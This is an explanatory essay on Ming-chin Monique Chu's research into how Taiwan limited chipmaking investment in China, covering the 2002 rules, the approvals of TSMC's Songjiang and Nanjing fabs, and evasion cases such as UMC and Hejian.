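# Ming-chin Monique Chu's analysis of Taiwan's restrictions on chip investment in China

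## Chu's question and how she studied it

Ming-chin Monique Chu is a political scientist at the University of Southampton who studies semiconductors and their effect on relations between Taiwan, China and the United States. Semiconductors, or chips, store and process information in computers, phones, cars and missiles. Taiwan is a major producer of chips, and its government has long limited what Taiwanese chip companies may build in China. Money, engineers and know-how still crossed the Taiwan Strait, some with official permission and some in breach of the rules. Chu's best-known claim is that this movement did a good deal to build up China's own chip industry, which had long been weak.

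That outcome is odd because the government had the legal power to stop investment and a strong reason to use it. Four of Taiwan's five largest chipmaking companies had invested in Chinese plants by the end of 2006, according to *Why is Taiwan successful in holding a key position in the global value chain* (Mok, 2023), a Leiden University master's thesis that summarises much of Chu's evidence. In 2005 Taiwanese capital was already the largest source of foreign investment in China's chip industry, ahead of American, South Korean, European and Japanese capital.

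In *Impact of globalization on security*, a short account of her research, Chu traces her interest in the subject to her doctoral years at Cambridge. *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, her 2008 article in China Perspectives, presented what its abstract calls "preliminary findings" on why the chip industry was moving to China, how companies broke Taiwan's regulations in the process, and what strategic problems followed for Taiwan and the United States. Her thesis became a book, *The East Asian Computer Chip War* (2013). She and Scott Kastner then edited *Globalization and Security Relations across the Taiwan Strait* (2014), which includes another chapter by Chu on chips. *China's defence semiconductor industrial base in an age of globalisation*, published online in February 2023 and in print in the Journal of Strategic Studies in 2024, covers the military side. Its abstract describes a flow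 of resources from Taiwan to Chinese chip organisations with links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

### Fabs, wafers and process nodes

Engineers design a chip's circuit, a factory called a fab prints it onto silicon, and another plant packages and tests the result. Some companies handle all three stages themselves. Others, such as Nvidia, only design chips and send the designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other companies. TSMC and UMC are Taiwan's two leading foundries.

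Chips weigh very little and their production stages are easy to separate, so companies can put each stage in a different country. Mok lists both among the conditions that, according to Chu's book, allowed the industry to spread across borders. Packaging and testing went abroad first because they need many workers but comparatively little skill. Taiwan entered the business this way when Texas Instruments approved an assembly plant there in 1968. Fabs, the part of the business in which Taiwan came to excel, are harder to move because they cost far more and need experienced engineers.

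Two numbers largely describe a fab. One is wafer size, the diameter of the silicon disc on which the machines print chips. Older fabs use 8-inch (200 mm) wafers and newer ones use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so the larger wafer has (300/200)² = 2.25 times the surface and yields more than twice as many chips of a given size. This mainly lowers the cost of each chip and doesn't directly improve its quality.

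The other number is the process node, a generation of chipmaking technology that engineers name by a length. Around 2000 they usually gave this length in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). They now give it in nanometres (thousandths of a micron), so a 0.18-micron process is a 180-nanometre one. Smaller nodes are more advanced. If engineers halve the length and width of a transistor, the tiny switch from which they build circuits, four fit where one did before. In recent generations the length is only a label and doesn't match any one part of the transistor. Nvidia's Blackwell chip holds around 208 billion transistors, according to the Observer Research Foundation's *The Global Microchip Conflict*. Shrinking transistors made this possible, but it also made chips much harder and more expensive to manufacture.

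In *China's Strides in Weaponising the Legacy Chips Supply Chain*, Chin (2025) defines "legacy" chips as those made at about 28 nanometres and above, and finds them in cars, industrial equipment, energy systems and defence electronics. A fab that is out of date for making phone chips may therefore still have military value.

A government that wants to let old technology go abroad and keep new technology at home can set the threshold by wafer size or process node. In March 2002, while Taiwan was debating whether to allow 8-inch fabs in China, Liu (2002) proposed in the Taipei Times that companies should earn the right to move by making progress on 12-inch fabs in Taiwan. Officials can check wafer size because a fab's machines handle one diameter, and a company can't convert them quietly. The process node would matter more to a security ministry, but engineers can move a fab to a finer process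 in steps, with some new equipment, inside the same building. Neither threshold restricts engineers who leave jobs in Taiwan to work in Shanghai.

### What Chu set out to explain

Taipei worries about chip investment in China because Beijing claims Taiwan as its own. *US-China tech war*, in the South China Morning Post, describes a Taiwanese government that wants to protect core technologies and stop mainland companies from poaching its engineers. The chip industry is also central to Taiwan's economy. Chips and related assemblies made up 28.5% of the island's exports in 2018, according to Mok, and Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts TSMC's share of the world's most advanced chips above 90%. Taiwan's lead was narrower when Chu began her research, but the interests of its chip companies could already conflict with its security. A company may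 profit from opening a fab in Shanghai, but the fab also adds to the industrial strength of the state that Taiwan has most reason to fear.

In the introduction to *The East Asian Computer Chip War*, Chu poses four questions:

1. How much does the chip industry matter to national power and security?
2. Why and how did Taiwan's chip industry migrate to China?
3. What did the migration mean for security relations among Taiwan, China and the United States?
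4. How far does this case explain the effect of globalization on security more generally?

Chu uses "sectoral migration" for a movement that she measures by flows of technology, talent and capital, though the industry as a whole did not leave Taiwan. The term covers both a Taiwanese company that opens a Chinese subsidiary and a new company in China with Taiwanese founders, staff or shareholders. This breadth matters when judging Taipei's rules, because a rule on what Taiwanese companies may build abroad can restrict the subsidiary much more easily than the start-up.

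Mok gives the fullest summary of Chu's measurements of the flows of capital and people. Official figures show approved Taiwanese investment in electronic parts and components rising from about US$500 million in 2000 to US$2 billion in 2007. That category is wider than chips, so it overstates the chip industry's share, but it also omits undeclared investment. The figures for people are more informative. In 2005 more than 1,200 Taiwanese engineers and executives worked for chip companies in China, about 650 of them at the Shanghai foundry SMIC, and they helped train some 13,000 local engineers and technicians.

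Technology has no natural unit of measurement, so Chu sorted the transfers by pattern. In the most common pattern in fabrication and packaging, a company got approval from Taipei and passed mature technology to its own Chinese subsidiary. In other cases, a plant in China bought second-hand equipment and relied on Taiwanese engineers to run it, or a company started with Taiwanese help and grew strong enough to obtain better technology from other foreign partners. Some companies won approval for low-end work and later moved on to production that Taipei had forbidden. Chip designers mostly sent routine parts of a project to China and kept the specification and layout in Taiwan. A fair amount of what Chu counts as migration was therefore legal and involved old technology.

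According to Mok's summary, Chu says companies went to China mainly for access to its market and its supply of engineers and technicians. Subsidies, tax breaks and lower costs were secondary, as were political motives, which for some included a wish to contribute to China's rise.

Chu's argument relies heavily on her definitions of economic, technological and defence security, which she sets out in the book's introduction. Economic security means that a country can compete in world markets while its citizens' incomes grow, and that other states cannot use economic pressure to dictate its decisions. Technological security concerns a country's technological assets, including the "chip gap" between it and its rivals. Defence security is the traditional kind, the protection of territory through military strength and alliances.

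For the economic kind, Chu adopts the view of Realism, the school of international relations that treats states as rivals for power. Realists look at relative gains, so if a new fab makes both Taiwan and China richer but helps China more, a Realist counts that as a loss for Taiwan. An economist who cares about absolute prosperity probably wouldn't. Some of the disagreement over whether the migration harmed Taiwan comes from this choice between relative and absolute gains, and evidence about fabs can't settle that part. Chu defends her choice by arguing that Taiwan is a vulnerable state whose economy is a vital source of its power, which seems reasonable for a place with so few formal allies.

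She also treats the chip industry as part of the defence industrial base, because in many countries it supplies the armed forces. Military capability may therefore spread when chip production spreads abroad. This potential does not show that a particular fab ever made chips for a particular weapon, which is harder to establish.

The book's first central argument is that the globalization of the chip industry across the strait deepened and added to China's own chipmaking capability, and that this poses long-term economic, technological and defence challenges to relations among the three governments "in a complex and contingent way". That qualifier is fair, but it makes the claim hard to refute because Chu gives the direction of the effect and leaves its size open. Her second argument is that globalization in general changes the agency and scope of security (who can threaten or protect whom,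 and over what), the autonomy and capacity of states, the balance of power, and the nature of conflict.

Chu credits most of that list to the political scientist Jonathan Kirshner. She also builds on Stephen Brooks, who argued that the United States gained in the late Cold War by using foreign suppliers for its weapons, while the Soviet Union fell behind by trying to make everything itself. The foreign suppliers the Pentagon had in mind were all in allied countries, namely Japan and the NATO members. Brooks's fairly optimistic conclusion may not apply to Taiwan, whose chip companies were taking a strategic industry to an adversary of their government.

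### Interviews as evidence of hidden business

Chu relied mainly on elite interviews, which are research interviews with people who have authority or inside knowledge, here mostly policy-makers and people in the industry. She says she conducted over 160 rounds, though she may have spoken to fewer people than that, since some may have been interviewed more than once. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, in an endorsement on Routledge's page for *The East Asian Computer Chip War*, gives the number as more than 150, which is consistent with Chu's figure. Chu says she combined the interview results with secondary data, meaning material that others had already collected or published.

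Her access seems to have been unusual. Peter Nolan, a Cambridge professor, writes on the same page that she gained deep access to the industry in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Nolan wrote the book's foreword, so his comment is a recommendation rather than an independent review.

Interviews are well suited to this subject because a company that breaks an investment rule has good reason to keep the deal out of the official figures. A researcher who relied on those figures would conclude that the rules were working, but Chu's interviewees told her otherwise. In a passage that Mok quotes, she writes that Taiwanese investment reached China "through many hands and places to skirt Taipei's regulations", so the official totals were too low. Such interviews can establish that a route existed, how it worked, and whether the official figures are too high or too low, but not how much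 money took the route, because each executive knows about only a few deals.

The people who talk also have interests of their own. An executive who moved money illegally will want to play it down, while a competitor may want to exaggerate it, and Chu could interview only those who agreed to see her. Mok relates a case from Chu's book in which a vice-president of Realtek, a Taiwanese chip designer, described the funding of a Chinese design company called Actions Semiconductor as an investment that major shareholders had made in a "personal capacity". By this account the shareholders later pulled out. When Actions's successor listed in Shanghai in 2021, its prospectus showed that the controlling shareholder was a company with ties to the family of Realtek's long-serving chairman. The account and the prospectus may both be true, since people can sell a stake and buy another, but the closeness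 of the connection became clear only from the prospectus, about sixteen years after the events.

Agreement between researchers makes the evidence slightly stronger. Mok also cites interviews by Douglas Fuller, another scholar of the industry, who found that at least seven of Taiwan's ten largest chip design companies had subsidiaries or design centres in China and that two might be hiding theirs from the authorities. But Fuller faced the same reticent industry, and interviews like these can do little more than suggest that companies are hiding operations.

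Another limit is that interviews and headcounts can show what Taiwan put into China's chip industry, but not what China would have managed without it. SMIC, for one, also drew on American, Japanese, German and Singaporean sources. Chu's evidence can support her claim that the migration was "significant in boosting" the Chinese industry, but not a claim that Taiwan created it.

Mok has a different complaint, that Chu explains why companies wanted to leave but neglects why the state seemed to let them. The complaint has some merit, since the appeal of China's markets and engineers doesn't explain why the state would grant a permit. Chu's current research comes closer to this question. According to the University of Southampton's page *Dr Ming-chin Monique Chu*, she is comparing economic statecraft, the use of economic tools for strategic ends, in the American, Chinese and Taiwanese chip industries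 to learn how such measures work and what makes them more or less effective. The Chiang Ching-kuo Foundation is supporting the project with €78,000 from July 2025 to June 2028.

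## How Taiwan limited and reviewed chip plants in China

Taiwan banned its companies from making chips in China until 2002. Yang and Hung (2003), in *Taiwan's Dilemma Across the Strait*, trace the ban back more than two decades. In 1996 the government also capped any single investment in China at US$50 million, under a policy called "no haste, be patient". By 2001 Taiwan's economy was in serious trouble and Chinese demand for chips was growing fast. That August the government proposed a looser policy, "active opening, effective management", and months of lobbying and protest followed.

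On 29 March 2002, Premier Yu Shyi-kun announced that Taiwanese chipmakers could have up to three 8-inch fabs in China by 2005, but a company had to reach volume production on 12-inch wafers in Taiwan before it could apply. Yu expected Taiwan to have about eight new 12-inch fabs by 2005, with as much capacity as twenty 8-inch fabs, far more than the three allowed in China. The government also wanted Taiwan to keep a lead of at least five years in chips.

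### The conditions and what they were meant to prevent

The Ministry of Economic Affairs, which writes the investment rules, spent the spring and summer turning Yu's announcement into a procedure. Judging by TIPLO's *Draft of the management mechanism for 8-inch wafer fabrication plants* (2002), a Taiwanese patent law firm's translation of a newspaper report from March, its officials mainly feared that money spent on fabs in China would no longer be available for fabs in Taiwan, and that Taiwan would lose technology.

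On 24 April the ministry began accepting applications for 8-inch fabs but kept chip design, packaging and testing on its prohibited list, according to TIPLO's *Application for investing in an 8” wafer fabrication facility in Mainland China* (2002). These priorities were odd, since packaging requires less skill than fabrication.

Detailed guidelines followed on 9 August and took effect three days later. They contained six requirements, which TIPLO's *Application for Setting Up Wafer Fab in Mainland China Open* (2002) gives in translation. In simpler words, they were:

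1. The applicant is a chipmaker based in Taiwan.
2. It has invested in a 12-inch fab in Taiwan that has reached "basic mass production".
3. It keeps control of the company in China and, in principle, invests in it directly.
4. It gets priority if its investment consists of existing equipment from one of its old fabs.
5. The fab in China uses a process of 0.25 micron or older.
6. The applicant, and not the company in China, owns the intellectual property that is rightly the applicant's.

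A 12-inch fab counted as being in basic mass production once customers had approved its process and it had shipped their orders for at least six months in a row, as Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported. At the time, only TSMC and UMC could make chips on 12-inch wafers in Taiwan.

The 12-inch condition was meant to protect investment and jobs in Taiwan by requiring a company to build a replacement fab there before moving 8-inch work to China. According to Yang and Hung, the head of Taiwan's labour council cited an estimate that 18,000 jobs would disappear by 2005 if new 12-inch fabs did not make up for the 8-inch work that left. The condition was a real barrier for smaller chipmakers, but it is doubtful how much it changed the plans of the two big foundries, TSMC and UMC. Both had started 12-inch lines before Yu spoke, and they had good reason to build more anyway, since a 12-inch fab in volume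 production cuts costs by about 30%, according to IT World Canada's *Taiwan eases restrictions on China chip investments*.

The preference for used equipment had a similar purpose. A company that ships machines it already owns takes less cash out of Taiwan than one that buys new machines for China. Older machines also tend to use older technology. The economics minister argued that about 30% of Taiwan's chipmaking facilities were idle, so moving them would not eliminate jobs. The government postponed for two years any discussion of fabs with new equipment.

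Taiwanese companies usually invested in China through another country or territory, which made the money hard to follow. The ministry wanted direct investment so that it could track the capital from Taiwan to China. The conditions on control and intellectual property protected technology after the move. Without them, a Chinese partner could have taken over the subsidiary, or the subsidiary could have owned patents on Taiwanese engineers' work.

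The 0.25-micron limit was the restriction that protected technology most directly, and it roughly matched American restrictions on selling finer chipmaking equipment to China. *Shanghaied?* (Chase, Pollpeter and Mulvenon, 2004), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reports that the industry was by then moving to 12-inch wafers and processes of 0.18 micron or finer. It also reports that China's five-year plan called for 8-inch fabs at 0.18 to 0.35 micron and one or two 12-inch fabs at 0.13 to 0.18. Taipei could therefore keep Taiwanese companies' fabs in China about a generation behind the leading edge, but not the rest of China's chip industry.

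The March draft left the movement of engineers to the National Science Council, a government research body, which was to write separate rules for high-tech workers. When the cabinet tried to pass a law against such moves in April, most of Taiwan's information technology companies objected strongly, according to Yang and Hung.

Taiwan relied largely on paperwork to enforce its limits. According to TIPLO's *Wafer Fab Investing in Mainland China Must Reserve Controlling Power* (2002), which covers a July draft of the rules, an applicant had to explain how it would raise the money and what technology it would transfer. After approval, it had to file regular reports on its finances, technology, sales, research and staff. If a company withheld information or lied, the ministry could cancel its permit, reject its later applications and ask other agencies to stop its research subsidies and loans.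 These penalties were a serious threat to TSMC because most of its business was in Taiwan.

### TSMC's fab in Songjiang

A company needed two permits. A group of officials from several agencies first decided whether it could invest, and a group of experts later decided whether it could export the machines. TSMC was the first to try the procedure.

TSMC applied in September 2002 to build an 8-inch fab in Songjiang, on the outskirts of Shanghai. Semiconductor Digest (2002) reported that TSMC would own the whole fab, which would process 35,000 wafers a month and cost US$898 million over four years. Of that, US$842 million would go on buying, moving and installing machinery.

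The review committee had members from seven government bodies, including the central bank, the labour council and the Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy towards China. It first considered the case in December and asked for more information on staff, finance and TSMC's operations in Taiwan. On 22 January 2003 it questioned TSMC's executives for almost two hours, according to the Taipei Times (2003). Several members worried about local jobs. The committee also asked where US$527 million of the budget would come from, since TSMC planned to bring only US$371 million from Taiwan. TSMC answered that it would seek US$418 million from banks in China and take the other US$109 million from the fab's future revenue.

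This pleased the economics minister, Lin Yi-fu, because only about 41% of the money would leave Taiwan. Lin approved the plan in principle and asked for a fuller account of the finances. TSMC had also promised to invest NT$200 billion (about US$5.8 billion at the time) in three more 12-inch fabs in Taiwan over five years. That was more than six times the budget for Songjiang.

On 26 February the ministry's Investment Commission gave the first approval, which allowed TSMC to send up to 6% of the planned investment, or about US$50 million, to prepare the building (Taipei Times, 2003). The 6% limit probably came from the project's budget, in which machinery accounted for the other 94%. TSMC could now build the fab but not equip it. This gave the ministry strong leverage, because TSMC would be left with an empty building in Shanghai if it neglected its promises in Taiwan.

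For the second permit, TSMC had to show that its 12-inch production in Taiwan had reached an economic scale. Under the April 2002 principles, officials were to consider costs, output value, the share of good chips and market conditions. In 2004 the ministry certified that TSMC's 12-inch fab in Hsinchu was running near full capacity, according to a news report on DV Hardware.

The ministry approved TSMC's fab in Songjiang on 30 April 2004, DIGITIMES reported that day. TSMC could invest US$371 million over three years and move 8-inch equipment there for processes no finer than 0.25 micron, according to China Economic Review's *TSMC approved for Shanghai investment*. The cabinet still had to sign off, which the ministry called a formality. In October, TSMC (2004) announced that the fab had begun volume production that quarter.

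The review took almost 20 months but probably delayed production by much less. In February 2003 TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, had already moved the expected start from the end of that year to the second half of 2004, and production began then. Chase and colleagues explain that TSMC was in less of a hurry because its potential Chinese rivals were developing slowly.

TSMC waited longer for permission to use a finer process. It applied to use 0.18 micron in early 2005, according to a news report republished by SSTI, an American technology policy organisation. Approval came on 29 December 2006, and TSMC (2006) said it expected this to bring more orders in China. For almost two years, the company had a working fab and customers for the better process, and lacked only the permit. China Economic Review's *Lost in the fog* points out that Taipei could wreck a business plan just by delaying a decision.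 Delay may be useful to a government that wants to slow investment without refusing it, but it affects only companies that ask for permission.

Chu's figures suggest that little of the movement to China went through the review procedure. Of the more than 1,200 Taiwanese she counted at chip companies in China in 2005, only about 100 worked at TSMC's Shanghai fab, according to Mok. Around 200 worked at Hejian, a Chinese foundry whose ties to UMC the government was then investigating. Her cases of forbidden production also show that companies didn't always follow the terms of their permits. The title of Chu's 2008 article, *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, gives a fair idea of her view of the rules.

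### How the limits loosened

By 2006 Taiwan's 0.25-micron limit was stricter than the international one. Montgomery, an editor at Semiconductor Digest, noted that Taiwanese companies could make chips abroad at 0.18 micron under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries on sensitive goods. The March 2002 draft had listed "international synchronization" among its principles, which presumably meant keeping Taiwan's rules in line with international limits such as Wassenaar's.

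The government found it hard to act on that principle. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, reported in an August cable, *Cross-Strait Semiconductor Investment* (2006), that the ministry had backed away from a promise to loosen the limit that month. Taipei had announced in April that it would allow packaging and testing plants in China, but had then rejected the only application.

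In December, four days after announcing a new review procedure for large or technologically sensitive investments, the ministry said it would approve several chip projects, two of which had been waiting for two years. In another cable, the American Institute in Taiwan (2006) suggested that the new procedure had given the government "political cover" for the decisions. That seems plausible, since ministers could present each approval as the result of stricter checks.

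Two of the projects were 8-inch, 0.25-micron fabs, one by Powerchip and one by ProMOS, according to Taiwan Today's *MOEA panel reviews, approves PRC-bound IT investment bids* (2006). Together with TSMC's fab, they brought the number approved to three, the limit Yu had set for 2005. None of the three belonged to UMC, one of the two companies best placed to apply in 2002. ProMOS also won approval to use 0.18-micron technology. The US-Taiwan Business Council praised that decision but asked for further reforms, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *US-Taiwan business council welcomes Taiwan approval of ProMOS 0.18-micron*.

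| Year | Wafer size | Finest process approved | Fabs in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2002 | None | None | None allowed |
| 2002 | 8-inch | 0.25 micron | Up to three allowed by 2005 |
| 2006 | 8-inch | 0.18 micron | Three approved by the end of the year (TSMC, Powerchip, ProMOS) |
| 2010 | 8-inch | 0.13 micron | Finer process at TSMC's existing fab |
| 2016 | 12-inch | 16 nanometres | TSMC's Nanjing fab approved |

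Ma Ying-jeou, who became president in 2008, wanted closer trade with China. In June 2009 he said that Taiwan might allow 12-inch fabs there, according to AP's *Taiwan May Loosen Restrictions on China Chip Investments* (2009). Until then the limit on wafer size had probably made little difference to the two big foundries, TSMC and UMC. Industry executives had told Chase and colleagues that neither would build 12-inch fabs in China even with permission, because both feared for their intellectual property.

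In September 2010, the Investment Commission relaxed the node limit again and allowed TSMC to use a 0.13-micron process at Songjiang, according to Cheng and Shen's *TSMC approved to produce on 0.13-micron in China*. The building and wafer size were the same as in 2004, when the process was 0.25 micron.

TSMC applied to build a 12-inch fab in China on 7 December 2015. It planned a wholly owned fab in Nanjing that would process 20,000 wafers a month at 16 nanometres from the second half of 2018 (TSMC 2015). Those wafers have the same surface area as 45,000 8-inch wafers, so the fab would be larger and far more advanced than the one in Songjiang. Focus Taiwan reported that the Investment Commission announced its approval on 3 February 2016. The approval allowed an investment of up to US$3 billion, according to Ho and Shen's *Taiwan MOEA approves TSMC 12-inch fab investment in China*.

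The decision took about two months, compared with almost 20 for Songjiang. Clarke (2016), in *TSMC's 300mm Chinese Wafer Fab Wins Approval*, writes that Taiwan had forbidden its companies to own and operate 12-inch fabs in China until this ruling. But TSMC is unlikely to have applied for something it knew to be illegal, so the government had probably settled the policy before December. TSMC signed its agreement with the city of Nanjing in March (TSMC, 2016). It was already making 16-nanometre chips in volume elsewhere, so the process would be at least two years old when the Chinese fab opened. Taipei had dropped the wafer limit and greatly relaxed the node limit, but it still expected China to get technology later than Taiwan.

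The number of fabs stayed small. TSMC and UMC had four in China between them in 2022, by Mok's count.

### The rules in 2026

Taiwan still screens its companies' investments in China, and some of its current rules closely resemble the 2002 conditions. According to Asia Times, Taiwanese investors must keep a controlling interest in their Chinese subsidiaries. In late 2023, Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council published a list of more than 20 core technologies that it wanted to keep from Beijing, including the know-how and raw materials for making chips smaller than 14 nanometres. TSMC's 16-nanometre process in Nanjing falls just outside that range, although the list is meant to protect technology in general and does not limit fabs.

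Asia Times also reports that Taiwanese investors now buy shares in China's growing chip companies purely as a financial investment, a problem the 2002 guidelines hardly addressed. A condition about controlling a subsidiary or owning its patents is of little use when the investor only holds some shares.

Under a separate policy, the government wants to keep TSMC's newest technology in Taiwan, wherever else the company builds. This became a political issue in March 2025, when TSMC announced a US$100 billion investment in the United States. Officials replied that the most advanced processes would stay in Taiwan until at least 2026, and that the review rules for advanced chip investments were aimed at China, not the United States, according to Chuang and Hsiao, in *Taiwan reassures on advanced chip review rules*. When TSMC announced another US$100 billion for the United States in July 2026, the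 government again said it would work to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

Taiwan's limits on China can keep a process out of China long after it has stopped being new. The policy on TSMC's newest technology applies even to friendly countries, but it only requires Taiwan to have each process first, so TSMC can take older processes abroad as it develops better ones. A process one generation behind TSMC's best might therefore be acceptable in Arizona but still much too advanced for Nanjing.

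## How companies lobbied against the rules and got round them

Taiwan's chipmakers wanted to be in China mainly because their customers were there. Chu ranks the market and engineers above lower costs, and executives gave similar reasons at the time. Morris Chang of TSMC predicted that Chinese demand for chips would grow by 20% a year for 20 years, an almost fortyfold increase. Chinese companies and joint ventures met only 14.5% of that demand in 1999, according to Yang and Hung. Chang called China "a conservative market" and said TSMC would have to make wafers there to sell there. UMC's vice-chairman, Peter Chang, said his company was "thinking of the internal market", the Taipei Times reported in March 2002.

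Costs were also lower in China. According to Yang and Hung, building a fab in Shanghai cost 35% less than in Taiwan, and water cost 60% less. But Liu Chin-hsin pointed out in the Taipei Times that Morris Chang still wanted to invest there even though he expected China's production costs to overtake Taiwan's within five years. This fits Chu's ranking, although an executive who needs a permit has good reason to talk about customers rather than cheap labour.

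Chase and colleagues cite an official estimate that Taiwan's high-tech companies would be short of 52,000 engineers and other workers. Yet the government barred Chinese specialists from taking jobs on the island, so companies that wanted to hire them had to go to China.

### The argument over 8-inch fabs

The government lifted its ban in March 2002 after more than a year of debate and heavy lobbying by TSMC and UMC. The companies mainly argued that 8-inch technology was not unique to Taiwan, so foreign competitors would take the Chinese market if Taiwanese companies stayed at home. They had some evidence for this, since China already had four 8-inch fabs and the Taipei Times reported that SMIC planned to license a 0.18-micron process from Toshiba of Japan and Chartered of Singapore. One supporter, Jeffrey Koo, warned that if the ban lasted another two years, the companies "may as well not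 even bother".

Opponents worried that other companies would follow the fabs to China. Liu wrote that chip designers, packagers and testers would move there after TSMC and UMC, and that China could then copy the whole cluster of companies around Hsinchu's science park. He cited a forecast from the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a state research body, that lifting the ban would cut Taiwan's chip output by NT$217.9 billion by 2005 and raise China's by the same amount. That was almost a third of the Taiwanese industry's annual output at the time.

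The computer industry had set a worrying precedent. Chase and colleagues report that China's share of Taiwanese computer hardware production passed 49% in 2002 and reached 60% in 2003. In March 2002, nearly 1,000 people joined a protest led by an engineers' association. Tsai Ing-wen, then head of the Mainland Affairs Council and later Taiwan's president, told the legislature that lifting the ban would be like releasing two tigers, which would eat the rabbits in China and then come back for the ones in Taiwan. She presumably meant that TSMC and UMC would grow in China and then crush smaller Taiwanese companies.

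The Taiwan Solidarity Union, a small party allied with former president Lee Teng-hui, had the most leverage. It held only 13 seats, but the ruling party needed its support in the legislature. The Union called off a protest after the cabinet agreed to consider delaying 8-inch fabs in China until 12-inch production in Taiwan was fully running. The 12-inch condition that Premier Yu announced that month therefore probably reflected party bargaining as well as economic planning. The big chipmakers could also accept it easily, since they said they already planned ten more 12-inch fabs in Taiwan.

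The warning about foreign rivals did not come true. According to the USITC, an American government trade agency, only two foreign companies had started fabricating chips in China by the end of 2007. TSMC was probably one of them. In 2008 foreign companies' fabs in China made only about US$1 billion of the world's US$227 billion in chips. The chipmakers were right that China could get 8-inch technology elsewhere. SMIC got its foreign technology in return for shares or production capacity. But the companies that used such technology in China were mostly Chinese, and they made over 80% of the country's chips from 2003 to 2008.

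The opponents' worst fears did not come true either. Liu put Taiwan's share of the world foundry business at 77% in 2002, and Mok gives 77.6% for 2022. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that the industry moved away. Taiwan also kept more than half of the world's packaging and testing, which Liu had expected to follow the fabs. Liu (2026) reported in *‘Not afraid’: TSMC brushes off mainland chip rivals amid AI boom* that TSMC expected its revenue to grow by more than 30% in 2026.

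This test is slightly unfair because the government adopted part of the opponents' programme. The forecast was about ending the ban, but the actual policy allowed three fabs and required companies to build 12-inch fabs at home first. The opponents were also partly right about know-how. By 2022 SMIC was the world's fourth-largest foundry, and *SMIC narrows Intel's metal pitch gap* (Li and Yang, 2026) describes a recent Huawei phone chip that SMIC made with a 7-nanometre-class process. But SMIC got its Taiwanese know-how from engineers who left their employers, and Liu had compared such people to "disbanded soldiers" who could not threaten Taiwan's industry while TSMC and UMC stayed at home.

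### Money through third countries

Companies did not have to win the argument in Taipei before they went, and Chu treats profit as their motive for breaking the rules.

The simplest method was to send money through a third territory. An investor bought a stake in a holding company in Hong Kong, the Cayman Islands or the British Virgin Islands, and the holding company paid for the plant in China. Taiwanese officials might see an investment in the Caribbean, or nothing if the investor used money that was already abroad. Taiwan's long ban on direct investment had made these indirect routes normal even for permitted projects, so forbidden projects were harder to spot.

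Estimates from the early 2000s give a rough idea of how much investment in China Taipei's official figures left out. Taipei put the investment it had approved at about US$30 billion in early 2003. Beijing's figure was about US$61.5 billion, and some economists and bankers thought the true total might be US$70–100 billion, according to Chase and colleagues. On these numbers, Taipei had approved between 30% and 49% of the money. Some of the gap may come from different ways of counting, and the estimates cover all industries, so they don't show how much went into chips, but they are consistent with Chu's interviews.

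Official figures could understate even a fully legal project. A count of capital from Taiwan would include less than half the budget of TSMC's fab in Songjiang and would leave out the engineers' knowledge, which was arguably worth more to China than the money.

Taiwan's government was undecided about whether to punish companies that had already invested in China without permission. In August 2001 a conference chaired by President Chen Shui-bian recommended letting them legalise their investments retroactively, while the Taiwan Solidarity Union wanted them punished. An amnesty would have given officials a better picture of where the money was, but it would also have shown other companies that they could invest first and seek permission later.

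Grace Semiconductor, a Shanghai foundry, shows how little Taiwanese money a company needed. Its founders were Winston Wong, whose father chaired the Taiwanese conglomerate Formosa, and Jiang Mianheng, the son of China's president. They incorporated it in the Cayman Islands in 2000, which Mok says was presumably to avoid Taipei's restrictions. Its funding included foreign private equity, Chinese bank loans and government subsidies. Taiwan's main contribution was the experienced engineers and managers Wong recruited, and he did not need an investment permit to hire them.

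### UMC and Hejian

A company could also help a Chinese foundry without owning any of it. UMC did this with Hejian, a foundry that a group of UMC employees set up in Suzhou, near Shanghai, in 2001. Clendenin (2005) called the connection "one of the island's worst kept secrets" in *UMC chairman denies doing wrong in letter to Taiwan prosecutor*. In 2002, when UMC was selling used 8-inch production lines, many people already believed the machines would end up in an undisclosed UMC venture in China, Yang and Hung report. UMC later denied transferring equipment to Hejian.

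By February 2005 Hejian could process about 30,000 wafers a month and offered processes as fine as 0.15 micron. TSMC, which had followed the rules, had only just begun volume production at its fab in Songjiang, where it was limited to 0.25 micron. Liu had warned in 2002 that the worst policy would be one that gave companies sneaking into China an advantage over those obeying the law. Hejian had gained such an advantage over TSMC, at least in timing and technology.

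In mid-February 2005 the authorities raided several UMC offices and the home of its vice-chairman, John Hsuan. They arrested Hejian's chairman, Hsu Chien-hwa, and released him the next day on US$315,000 bail. UMC's chairman, Robert Tsao, then published an open letter to the prosecutor in Taiwan's major newspapers. He wrote that he had decided to help Hejian on condition that neither UMC nor any of its employees invested in it and that nobody broke any regulations.

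Tsao gave commercial reasons for the help. Some of Hejian's founders had already decided to go to China, he wrote, and a stronger Hejian would hold back SMIC, which was becoming a rival to UMC. UMC might also buy Hejian once Taipei relaxed its rules. He admitted sending orders to Hejian but said the customers wanted chips made in China, so UMC had lost the business anyway.

Tsao's letter made it hard to claim that UMC and Hejian were unconnected. Prosecutors alleged that Hejian was using nearly 200 UMC patents. UMC told the stock exchange that it had not transferred or sold any patents to Hejian. A Hejian spokesperson said the company used only patents that it owned or had licensed, and denied any relationship with UMC "on any level". But Tsao acknowledged that Hejian was using UMC's patents and said he would not sue, because the patents would be useful in talks about buying Hejian. If he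 was right, Hejian's denial was false, though UMC's statement could still be literally true, since a company can let another use its patents without transferring them.

The weakness of the investment rules was that they dealt only with capital, ownership and permit terms. Hejian could benefit from UMC's customers, experience and patents before UMC held any of its shares. Rules covering every kind of help might also have applied to ordinary dealings between a foundry and its suppliers or partners.

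On 9 January 2006 prosecutors indicted Tsao and Hsuan, who had both retired from UMC's board that morning. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the charges were breach of trust and violations of accounting law. Breach of trust means that managers harmed the company they were supposed to serve, so Tsao's claim that helping Hejian was good for UMC was a useful defence. UMC (2006) called the indictment "purely political". China Economic Review linked the crackdown to Beijing's anti-secession law, which provided a legal basis for using force against Taiwan. The raids came a month before that law passed, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

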